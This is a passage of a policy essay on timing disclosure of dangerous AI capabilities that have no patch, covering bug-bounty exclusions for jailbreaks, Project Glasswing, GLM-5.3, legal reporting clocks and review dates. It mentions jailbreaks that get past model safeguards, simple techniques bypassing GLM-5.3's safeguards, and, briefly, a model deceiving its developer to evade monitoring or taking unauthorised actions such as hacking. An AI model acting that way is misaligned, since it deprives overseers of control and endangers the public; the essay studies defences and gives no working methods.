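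The study reports how quickly vendors promise to respond, but not how long they expect finders to keep quiet. Some vendors promise an answer within 90 days, and others only as soon as possible. The 90-day limit applies to the vendor's reply and doesn't give the finder a right to publish afterwards, as a disclosure deadline would.

Vendors are more likely to accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary software flaws. Nine in ten policies that mentioned model theft accepted reports of it, but only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its safeguards. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may not be feasible. OpenAI excluded some problems with its models because it couldn't fix them directly, though it offered another channel for reporting them.

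These exclusions are partly reasonable, because no company could keep a promise to repair every jailbreak. But Google's reason applies to jailbreaks as a class, and a developer can usually block the specific one a finder reports. A company that turns away all jailbreak reports gives up the chance to agree on a disclosure date for the AI problem best suited to a deadline. The finder then has no embargo to respect, and Longpre and colleagues report that many jailbreaks end up on social media. The point about the user's own session also fails when the conversation is about weapons, because the people harmed aren't taking part in it.

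Some companies have done the opposite. Anthropic extended its rewards to jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, in the hope that safeguards will improve as people attack them. This can make bypasses rarer and slow the rise of q, but it doesn't set a date by which the underlying capability will be fixed.

### Could a deadline make a developer withdraw the model?

It may seem too quick to conclude that μ is zero for a hosted model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists several steps a developer can take soon after learning of a danger. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often and for what. It can also switch off particular abilities or withdraw the model. Ines could tell the developer that she will go public in 14 days unless it has taken one of these steps.

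This objection is right about the hosted model. The developer can restrict access on its own, but it has an obvious reason to delay if it earns money from the model. If it would take 60 days without a deadline and 10 with one, the deadline spares the public 50 days in which attackers could use the model. A deadline has the same effect in ordinary software when the vendor can turn off a vulnerable feature with a feature flag.

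Ines can set a date for the developer to act, but if the developer misses it, she should publish only that fact and not the details. With a software flaw, the vendor's deadline and the publication date can be the same, because the vendor's action makes the details mostly harmless. But the details of the biological finding are dangerous both before and after the restriction. Project Zero's early notices are a good precedent for that announcement, since they name the vendor and the deadline without showing where the flaw is. She might have to be vaguer still, and leave out that her report is about biology.

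A threat to publish without the details is weaker, though perhaps not by much. Newspapers would be interested in a company that had ignored a grave safety report for two weeks, even if they couldn't find out what the report contained. Ines would need someone credible to confirm that the report was serious, because the developer could otherwise deny it and she couldn't prove it without revealing the details.

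Withdrawing a model is also a limited remedy. It takes the model away from vaccine researchers as well as attackers, helps only until another developer builds something equally capable, and doesn't affect weights that are already public. A deadline can still usefully get a hosted model restricted sooner, which gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't end the hazard.

### Finders already publish flaws that have no patch

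CERT/CC and Project Zero both publish flaws that have no patch. Under its old "WontFix" rule, Project Zero treated a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw as a reason to publish it at once. A reader could fairly ask why the lack of a patch should stop Ines from publishing.

The practice of publishing unpatched flaws at a deadline shows that the lack of a patch isn't enough to justify permanent secrecy. But this practice depends on conditions that the biological finding doesn't meet. Nearly all the vendors could have written a patch, and publishing the few flaws they didn't fix in time kept the threat of publication credible for thousands of others. Users could often disable the affected feature while they waited. Attackers who want to break into phones have plenty of other flaws to choose from, but someone who wants a biological weapon has far fewer alternatives.

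Project Zero made an exception to its disclosure deadline for Samsung's modems because publication would have helped attackers too much. It could still set a new date because patches were on their way. By the same reasoning, it could not set any date for a capability that cannot be patched.

Flaws that will never be fully repaired support the objection better. Sinha and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. It is insecure by design, and too many networks depend on it for it to be replaced. Because everyone in the field knows this, they can add safeguards and make attacks harder, as they also do for the Spectre flaws in processors. If the protocol's insecurity had been kept secret for decades, network operators would have trusted it too much.

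That is a good argument for telling people about a general weakness. The public should know that determined users can get around the safeguards of language models, and probably also that some models could help with weapons. Hospitals, governments and DNA manufacturers can plan for these risks without seeing a working method. The argument for publishing the method itself is much weaker. An operator who studies an attack on internet routing can often filter the false messages and restore the traffic, but a health agency that reads a method for making a weapon can't undo the deaths if someone uses it first.

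The size of the possible harm also matters. A finder who publishes hundreds of software flaws can accept that a few publications will cause harm if the policy gets vendors to patch faster overall. Suppose that publishing one weapons finding added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that killed 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths would be 100, from a single publication that speeds up no patch. Most such publications would appear to have done no harm, so it would be hard to judge from experience whether the policy was safe.

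### Secrecy without an end protects negligent developers

The most troubling objection to dropping deadlines for problems that nobody can patch is that developers would then have a reason to describe more of their problems as unpatchable. In software, finders adopted deadlines because vendors who set their own timetable were often slow.

A company could truthfully say that nobody can fully prevent jailbreaks, and Piao and colleagues found companies already using similar reasons to refuse reports. The scope section in the proposal by Cattell and colleagues would let a developer declare the same thing in its model card. A company could then keep selling a profitable model with poor safeguards and ask the finder to stay silent for the sake of public safety. Worse safeguards would make publication more dangerous, which would make the company's case for secrecy look stronger.

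This objection holds against any arrangement in which only the developer knows of the finding and decides how long to keep it secret. It also shows why the capability should be distinguished from the safeguards around it. The developer may be unable to remove the capability, but it can still repair a broken filter, answer its mail and limit access. Ines can set deadlines for all of these. She should not treat a bypass as unpatchable merely because the capability behind it is.

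The objection doesn't show that she should publish the method. Publishing a software flaw punishes a negligent vendor at some risk to its users, but they chose the product and may be able to stop using it. Publishing help with a biological weapon would endanger people who have never heard of the developer. Publication would also come too late to improve the developer's behaviour in this case, and once the method was public, the developer could argue that better safeguards on its own model would make little difference.

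The finder needs a way to hold the developer to account without informing attackers. An early-warning scheme, in which a government office or another independent body also receives the report, could provide one. That body could check whether the danger was real and whether the developer had acted, and order or recommend a restriction if it hadn't. This depends on the body being competent and willing to act, and it may be neither. An agency could fail to act on a report as easily as a company could, or it could want to use the capability as a weapon, as critics fear of the Chinese ministries that receive reports of unpatched software flaws. Even so, the developer would no longer be the only one deciding whether its silence was justified.

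## What can set the timing when there is no patch

Ines has found that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and there is no patch date to wait for. She, the developer and the agencies she tells need other events to time their actions by, and people have tried or proposed several.

| Trigger | What starts it | What ends it | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential notice | Someone finds the capability | Defenders have countermeasures | Countermeasures may take years |
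| Legal reporting clock | Usually an incident | A report reaches the authority | A finding without an incident may start no clock |
| Restricted access | A developer judges a model too dangerous to release | Rivals catch up, or safeguards improve | The developer doesn't control its rivals |
| Delayed release | A developer finds its safeguards inadequate | The developer is satisfied | Nobody else has to agree |
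| Review date | Secrecy begins | The reasons for secrecy no longer hold | Reviewers may renew it out of habit |

Most of these triggers affect who learns of the danger or who can use the model. They don't determine when a working method becomes public, and making it public may never be safe.

### Telling the defenders at once

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which Joe O'Brien and five colleagues wrote in 2024 after interviewing 66 experts, proposes that discovering a dual-use capability should trigger the response. The finder, who may be the developer, a hired tester, an outside researcher or a government evaluator, reports the capability to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm. Each type of risk has a lead agency, so the coordinator doesn't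 have to work out whom to call during a crisis. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more go to the President and the National Security Council.

The aim is to give defenders "maximal time to respond" before the capability becomes public. Giving a software vendor maximal time would mean returning to the old rule of waiting for the patch, which vendors abused. The risk of abuse is smaller here because most of the defenders didn't cause the problem. A health agency, for example, doesn't profit from a late vaccine the way a vendor may profit from a late patch. However, the developer is also a defender, and it does profit from delay.

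The proposal calls the lack of reporting deadlines a gap and recommends setting some. It models them on US rules for cyber incidents, which give companies that run critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour. Such deadlines control how soon the government hears of a capability, but not when the public does.

The office would be cheap to run, needing 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Getting people to report is harder. Companies fear that their trade secrets will leak, and a tester who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime just by receiving them. Hersman (2026), a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, adds in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that sharing a finding about weapons can break export-control law, so a company may be safer saying nothing. Hersman also found that in July 2026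 government and industry still had no established channel for biological findings.

Hersman proposes a classified centre where companies can share information, with a firewall so that nobody can use it to punish the company that supplied it. This would probably bring in more reports, but the centre couldn't hold a negligent developer to account, so another body would have to do that with its own evidence. Security clearances would limit who could help. She expects the cleared group to stay small and to include only US citizens, which would exclude many of the people who make vaccines.

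### A cyber example and a biological one

The 2024 proposal describes two invented cases. In the cyber case, an AI company finds partway through training that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. The company guards the model more closely, and federal agencies use it to find flaws in several industries so that the owners can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

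In this story, defenders patch the software that the model can attack, while the model keeps its capability. The patch rate μ is therefore zero for the model but not for its targets. Each flaw the agencies find can have its own embargo and deadline, and the capability stops being an emergency once defenders have fixed enough of them. The story's assumption that defenders have enough time may be optimistic. After more than a year of reports from Anthropic, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws.

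In the biological case, the working group tests the design tool's output in a military laboratory, then monitors the tool and its successors. It may ask the developer to limit access to people at recognised institutions who have a good reason to use the tool. The tool could attach a signed certificate to each design, stating what the user asked for, and companies that make DNA could refuse orders without one.

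The cyber case has an epilogue in which the attack fails, but the biological case realistically stops while the work is still going on. If many more groups can build the tool within 6 to 12 months and a vaccine takes three years, attackers could have the tool for at least two years before anyone has the vaccine. Keeping the original finding secret for longer wouldn't close that gap, because the other groups can build the tool without it.

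Early notice is therefore even more valuable for the biological finding than for the cyber one, though it doesn't guarantee safety. Defenders should start with better screening of DNA orders, which could plausibly be ready before the tool spreads, and treat the vaccine as protection for later.

### Legal clocks

Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of attacks on a flaw in its product to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available.

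Suppose the bank that was attacked through the document viewer tells the vendor on 10 March. The early warning is due on 11 March and the fuller notice on 13 March. If the vendor releases a patch on 4 May, the final report is due on 18 May. It could be due as early as 26 March if the vendor switches off embedded fonts on 12 March and that counts as a mitigating measure. If neither a patch nor a mitigating measure ever becomes available, the final report is never due. The authorities will still have had the first two notices, but nothing in this timetable requires anyone to return to the case.

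Laws written for AI mostly count from the discovery of an incident and don't wait for a remedy.

| Law, as enacted | What starts the clock | Time to report | Does a dangerous capability found in testing start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Probably not |
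| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | No, but other duties may cover it |

These clocks suit a hazard that nobody can patch, but Ines's finding wouldn't start them. Nobody has been hurt, and nobody has stolen the model. California's definition does cover some cases without harm, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Ines's finding doesn't fit that case either, because it concerns something a model could help a person do rather than something a model has done.

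*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, by the Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026), describes the same gap across US law. Developers have no broad duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule doesn't cover an evaluation that reveals alarming capabilities, because that isn't a cyber incident.

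Some reporting duties cover capabilities, on a schedule set by the calendar or by a product launch. Merken and Scarcella note that California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could help develop bioweapons, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 53, these companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. In the EU, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has reached "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes from the amount of computation used in training. The notice identifies a powerful model but doesn't describe what it can do with a virus. The code of practice also calls for a safety report on each such model at about the time of release.

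If Ines had found the capability before release, the authorities might therefore hear of it in a quarterly summary or a launch document. Three months is a long wait when other groups could have a similar tool in six months. These laws also bind developers, not outside finders like Ines, so she would have no duty to tell anyone.

A better legal trigger would be a test result. The developer would say in advance what result would count as dangerous, and would have perhaps 72 hours to report one confidentially. The threshold would be hard to choose, and many of the experts interviewed for the 2024 proposal complained, without prompting, that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A developer that dislikes reporting could test less, or dispute whether a model had reached the threshold. Several experts also warned that a system built to catch sudden jumps would miss a danger that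 grew gradually from one model to the next. Regular summaries are slow but better at catching gradual growth, so a test-based clock should supplement them.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 large organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

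Anthropic disclosed what Mythos Preview could do and described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, but it did not give the public access to the model. Attackers who read about it still had to build or steal something similar.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the head start at 6 to 12 months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within that time, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic set no date for its own general release, which would have to wait for safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

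Ten days later the US government showed that it could also close access, by forcing Anthropic to take the newer Mythos 5 offline, along with Fable 5, the version with safeguards. Anthropic objected that the cause was one narrow jailbreak. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the players made up the rules as they went along. A head start is less useful to defenders if they can lose their tools without warning, even when the government has a good reason.

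In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access. Security professionals can apply for a tier based on the work they do, and Glasswing's members move into one of the tiers.

### What the head start achieved

The best evidence on Glasswing's effects is Mosk's study of public vulnerability records. He compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred for the whole study period, October 2025 to September 2026. The firms differ greatly in size, so he compared growth rather than totals. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the extra growth among the firms with access measures the effect of access.

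Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Access added roughly 36, and the increase was largest for the flaws that could do the most damage. Thirteen firms are few for a statistical test, so Mosk also estimated the effect for each one separately. If access had made no difference, an average effect this large would occur about twice in a thousand tries. He found no effect when he repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier.

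Compared with 26 large firms outside China, however, the estimated increase is only about 40%, and much less certain. That comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have gained access after that, so it misses the months when disclosures were highest. Those firms could also use good public models that Chinese firms couldn't.

Patching seems to have kept up with disclosure. Vendors with access fixed flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative about as quickly as before, and Linux distributions didn't slow down either. But these records include only flaws that firms have disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while the 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take almost two years. The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 came from about 50 organisations, but it suggests that most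 of the flaws found were still unpatched.

The fall in the share of flaws exploited is not clear evidence of an effect on attackers, because the share also falls when firms disclose more flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 1.4% of them, or five, within a month. If the firms disclosed another 470 a month and attackers exploited none of those, the share would fall by more than half, to 0.6%, even though attackers were still exploiting the same five flaws.

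Mosk recognises this and calls the fall suggestive. He attributes it to dilution because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. His data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used between April and September before the launch, so any benefit would take longer to appear.

Glasswing therefore helped defenders find flaws sooner without setting off a visible wave of attacks, but nobody has yet shown that it prevented any attacks. The study also follows flaws only until the vendor releases a patch, and the head start doesn't help users until they install that patch.

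### How GLM-5.3 ended the head start

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to get better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to let anyone download the weights about two weeks later, once it had finished its security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Until then only selected partners could use the model. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

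The weights were public by early September, less than five months after Glasswing began. The gap had closed quickly on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, and Z.ai's previous model, released in June, scored 21.4. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 by Z.ai's own count. The scores come from different testers, but 57 and 54 are close enough that the exact order hardly matters.

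In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the models it had been giving defenders time to prepare for "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never got past those of Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the result isn't surprising, because people who have downloaded a model can try as often as they like and the developer can't block them.

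In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence against less noticeable harm, because an attacker who runs the model on a private computer leaves no record with Z.ai, and a victim can seldom tell which model wrote an exploit.

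GLM-5.3 ended the head start for one level of capability. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 on the same test, so restricting that model could still keep some capability from attackers. But once an open model nearly matches Mythos Preview, withholding Mythos Preview mostly hurts defenders who aren't on the access list. The release of a comparable open model is therefore a good time to widen access to a restricted one. Anthropic opened its new tiers about a month after the GLM-5.3 weights were released.

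The length of such a head start is partly predictable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the model Z.ai released in June had about the same cyber ability as an American model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, matched it to one American model from February and another from the previous November. These comparisons suggest a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.3 arrived near the short end of that range, much sooner than Anthropic's forecast of many such models within 6 to 12 months. Anyone planning a head start should assume about four months and patch the most dangerous flaws first.

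The event may also be hard to notice. Z.ai announced its model two weeks before releasing the weights, but a developer could publish without warning, and a government that had built or stolen a comparable model would presumably keep quiet. Even an open release, which gives everyone the capability, doesn't show when the first attacker got it.

### Holding back a release

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks and limiting employees' use of it. He said that without better safeguards, people were more likely to misuse the model and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by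 January".

Unlike a disclosure deadline, the six weeks end with a decision, which Anthropic has to make around 11 January, and it can choose to wait. When a release is irreversible, setting a date for a decision is much safer than setting a date for the release. Z.ai's two weeks ended with the release of weights that nobody can recall, and if Fasano and colleagues are right, the safeguards weren't ready.

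The delay depends on the company's own judgement, since Amodei's condition is that "we" are satisfied. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which should make a weak safeguard harder to ignore, but a company under pressure from competitors may be satisfied quickly. This isn't an accusation against Anthropic, which accepted a delay it could have avoided, but the next developer may be less patient.

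A six-week delay would also take up between a fifth and a third of a four-to-seven-month lead over rivals. If Anthropic spends the time on filters, its model will be safer to release, but software will be no harder to attack when a rival releases a similar model without filters. The delay would protect more people if vetted defenders could use the model in the meantime, as they could with Mythos Preview.

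### Review dates

On a review date, which is set when secrecy begins, the people keeping a finding secret must justify the secrecy again to someone outside their group. Nothing becomes public automatically on that date. Suppose Ines reports the biological finding on 1 February and the coordinator sets the first review for 2 May, 90 days later. That day, the reviewers look at what has changed.

| What the reviewers find | What they do |
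|---|---|
| Countermeasures are progressing and nobody else seems to have the capability | Keep the secret and set another date |
| Someone who could help doesn't know about it | Tell them in confidence |
| The developer hasn't restricted the model | Order a restriction if they can, or announce that the developer ignored a serious report |
| A comparable model has public weights | Warn the public in general terms and give defenders more help |
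| Publication would help defenders more than attackers | Publish the details |

Hersman suggests a similar-sounding approach, "time-driven downgrading", in which secret material loses some of its protection after a set period. This works well for information that becomes less sensitive over time, such as the fact that a particular group tried to misuse a model last spring. A method for making a pathogen is no less deadly after five years, so its protection shouldn't expire by default.

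A few existing commitments resemble review dates. Anthropic promised to report publicly on Glasswing within 90 days and has given itself until January to reconsider the delayed model. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Under these commitments someone has to look at the danger again, but no outsider has to ask whether the secrecy is still necessary.

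The interval between reviews should depend on how fast capabilities spread. If a rival model is equally likely to appear on any day, a reviewer checking every 90 days will find it an average of 45 days later. With annual reviews, the average delay is six months, about as long as the whole head start. Events such as a leak, the theft of the model or a second report of the same capability should also bring the next review forward.

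Frequent reviews take a lot of work. If each secret lasts three years and is reviewed quarterly, a coordinator receiving 100 reports a year would have about 300 open cases and 1,200 reviews a year, which 15 people could manage. At 1,000 reports a year, the same staff would face 12,000 reviews, or more than three per person every working day, on top of their other duties. Those reviews would be too rushed to be useful, so the office would have to reserve quarterly reviews for the most serious findings and review the others only when an event prompted it.

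Renewing secrecy out of habit is a greater danger than reviewers' workload. Reviewers will get the blame if they publish a method that someone then uses, but will probably never hear about it if they renew a pointless secret, so they will lean towards renewal even when they have plenty of time. It would help to have a new person write the justification each time, and to require a specific reason, such as a screening system due in August, instead of a general statement that the information remains sensitive.

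The rule must also cover what happens if nobody holds the review. Releasing the details automatically would make the review date a disclosure deadline, with all its faults, but doing nothing could leave a forgotten finding secret forever. The safest default is to send the case to a higher authority and publish the number of overdue reviews. The coordinator could also publish how many findings it is keeping secret and for how long, which would reveal almost nothing to attackers.

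### Unequal access and early publication

Any restriction leaves some defenders out. Four employees of the cable company Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, object to AI developers choosing privately who gets early access. No single company knows every product that critical infrastructure depends on, so whole industries may go unprotected. Firms with access also gain a commercial advantage over those without, who can't tell whether they were rejected for a reason or overlooked. Comcast, as an infrastructure operator, would presumably like access, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

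Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese firms is the clearest example. Mosk compares it to an export control. Keeping a powerful tool away from companies that might share it with a hostile government is a serious reason for the exclusion. But the Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use as botnets. An unfixed flaw in such a router can harm an owner in Brazil and whoever the botnet attacks next.

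Outside researchers have slightly reduced the inequality between firms with access to the model and firms without it. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. But these researchers didn't have the model, so the extra attention to firms without access came from people with weaker tools.

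Publishing the capability would remove the inequality by giving everyone access, including attackers. Giving more vetted users access would bring much of the same benefit with less risk. Aspen Digital's proposal calls for public rules on who is eligible, what they owe in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process and who sets its terms. A developer can publish these rules without revealing anything about how to attack a system. Anthropic's tiers are a step in this direction, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

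Keeping a secret too long is also easier to correct than publishing too early. If reviewers keep a secret 90 days too long, they can correct the error at the next review. That correction doesn't help the people harmed in those 90 days, so it doesn't justify leaving hospitals off the list. But if reviewers publish a weapons method 90 days too early, they can't make it secret again. When they can't tell which error they are about to make, they should keep the method secret and widen the group of people who can prepare for its use.

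That group can be larger for a cyber capability than for a biological one. A water company needs to run the model on its own code, so Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. A company that screens DNA orders may need to know which sequences to refuse, but its staff don't need to see the conversation in which a model explained how to use them.
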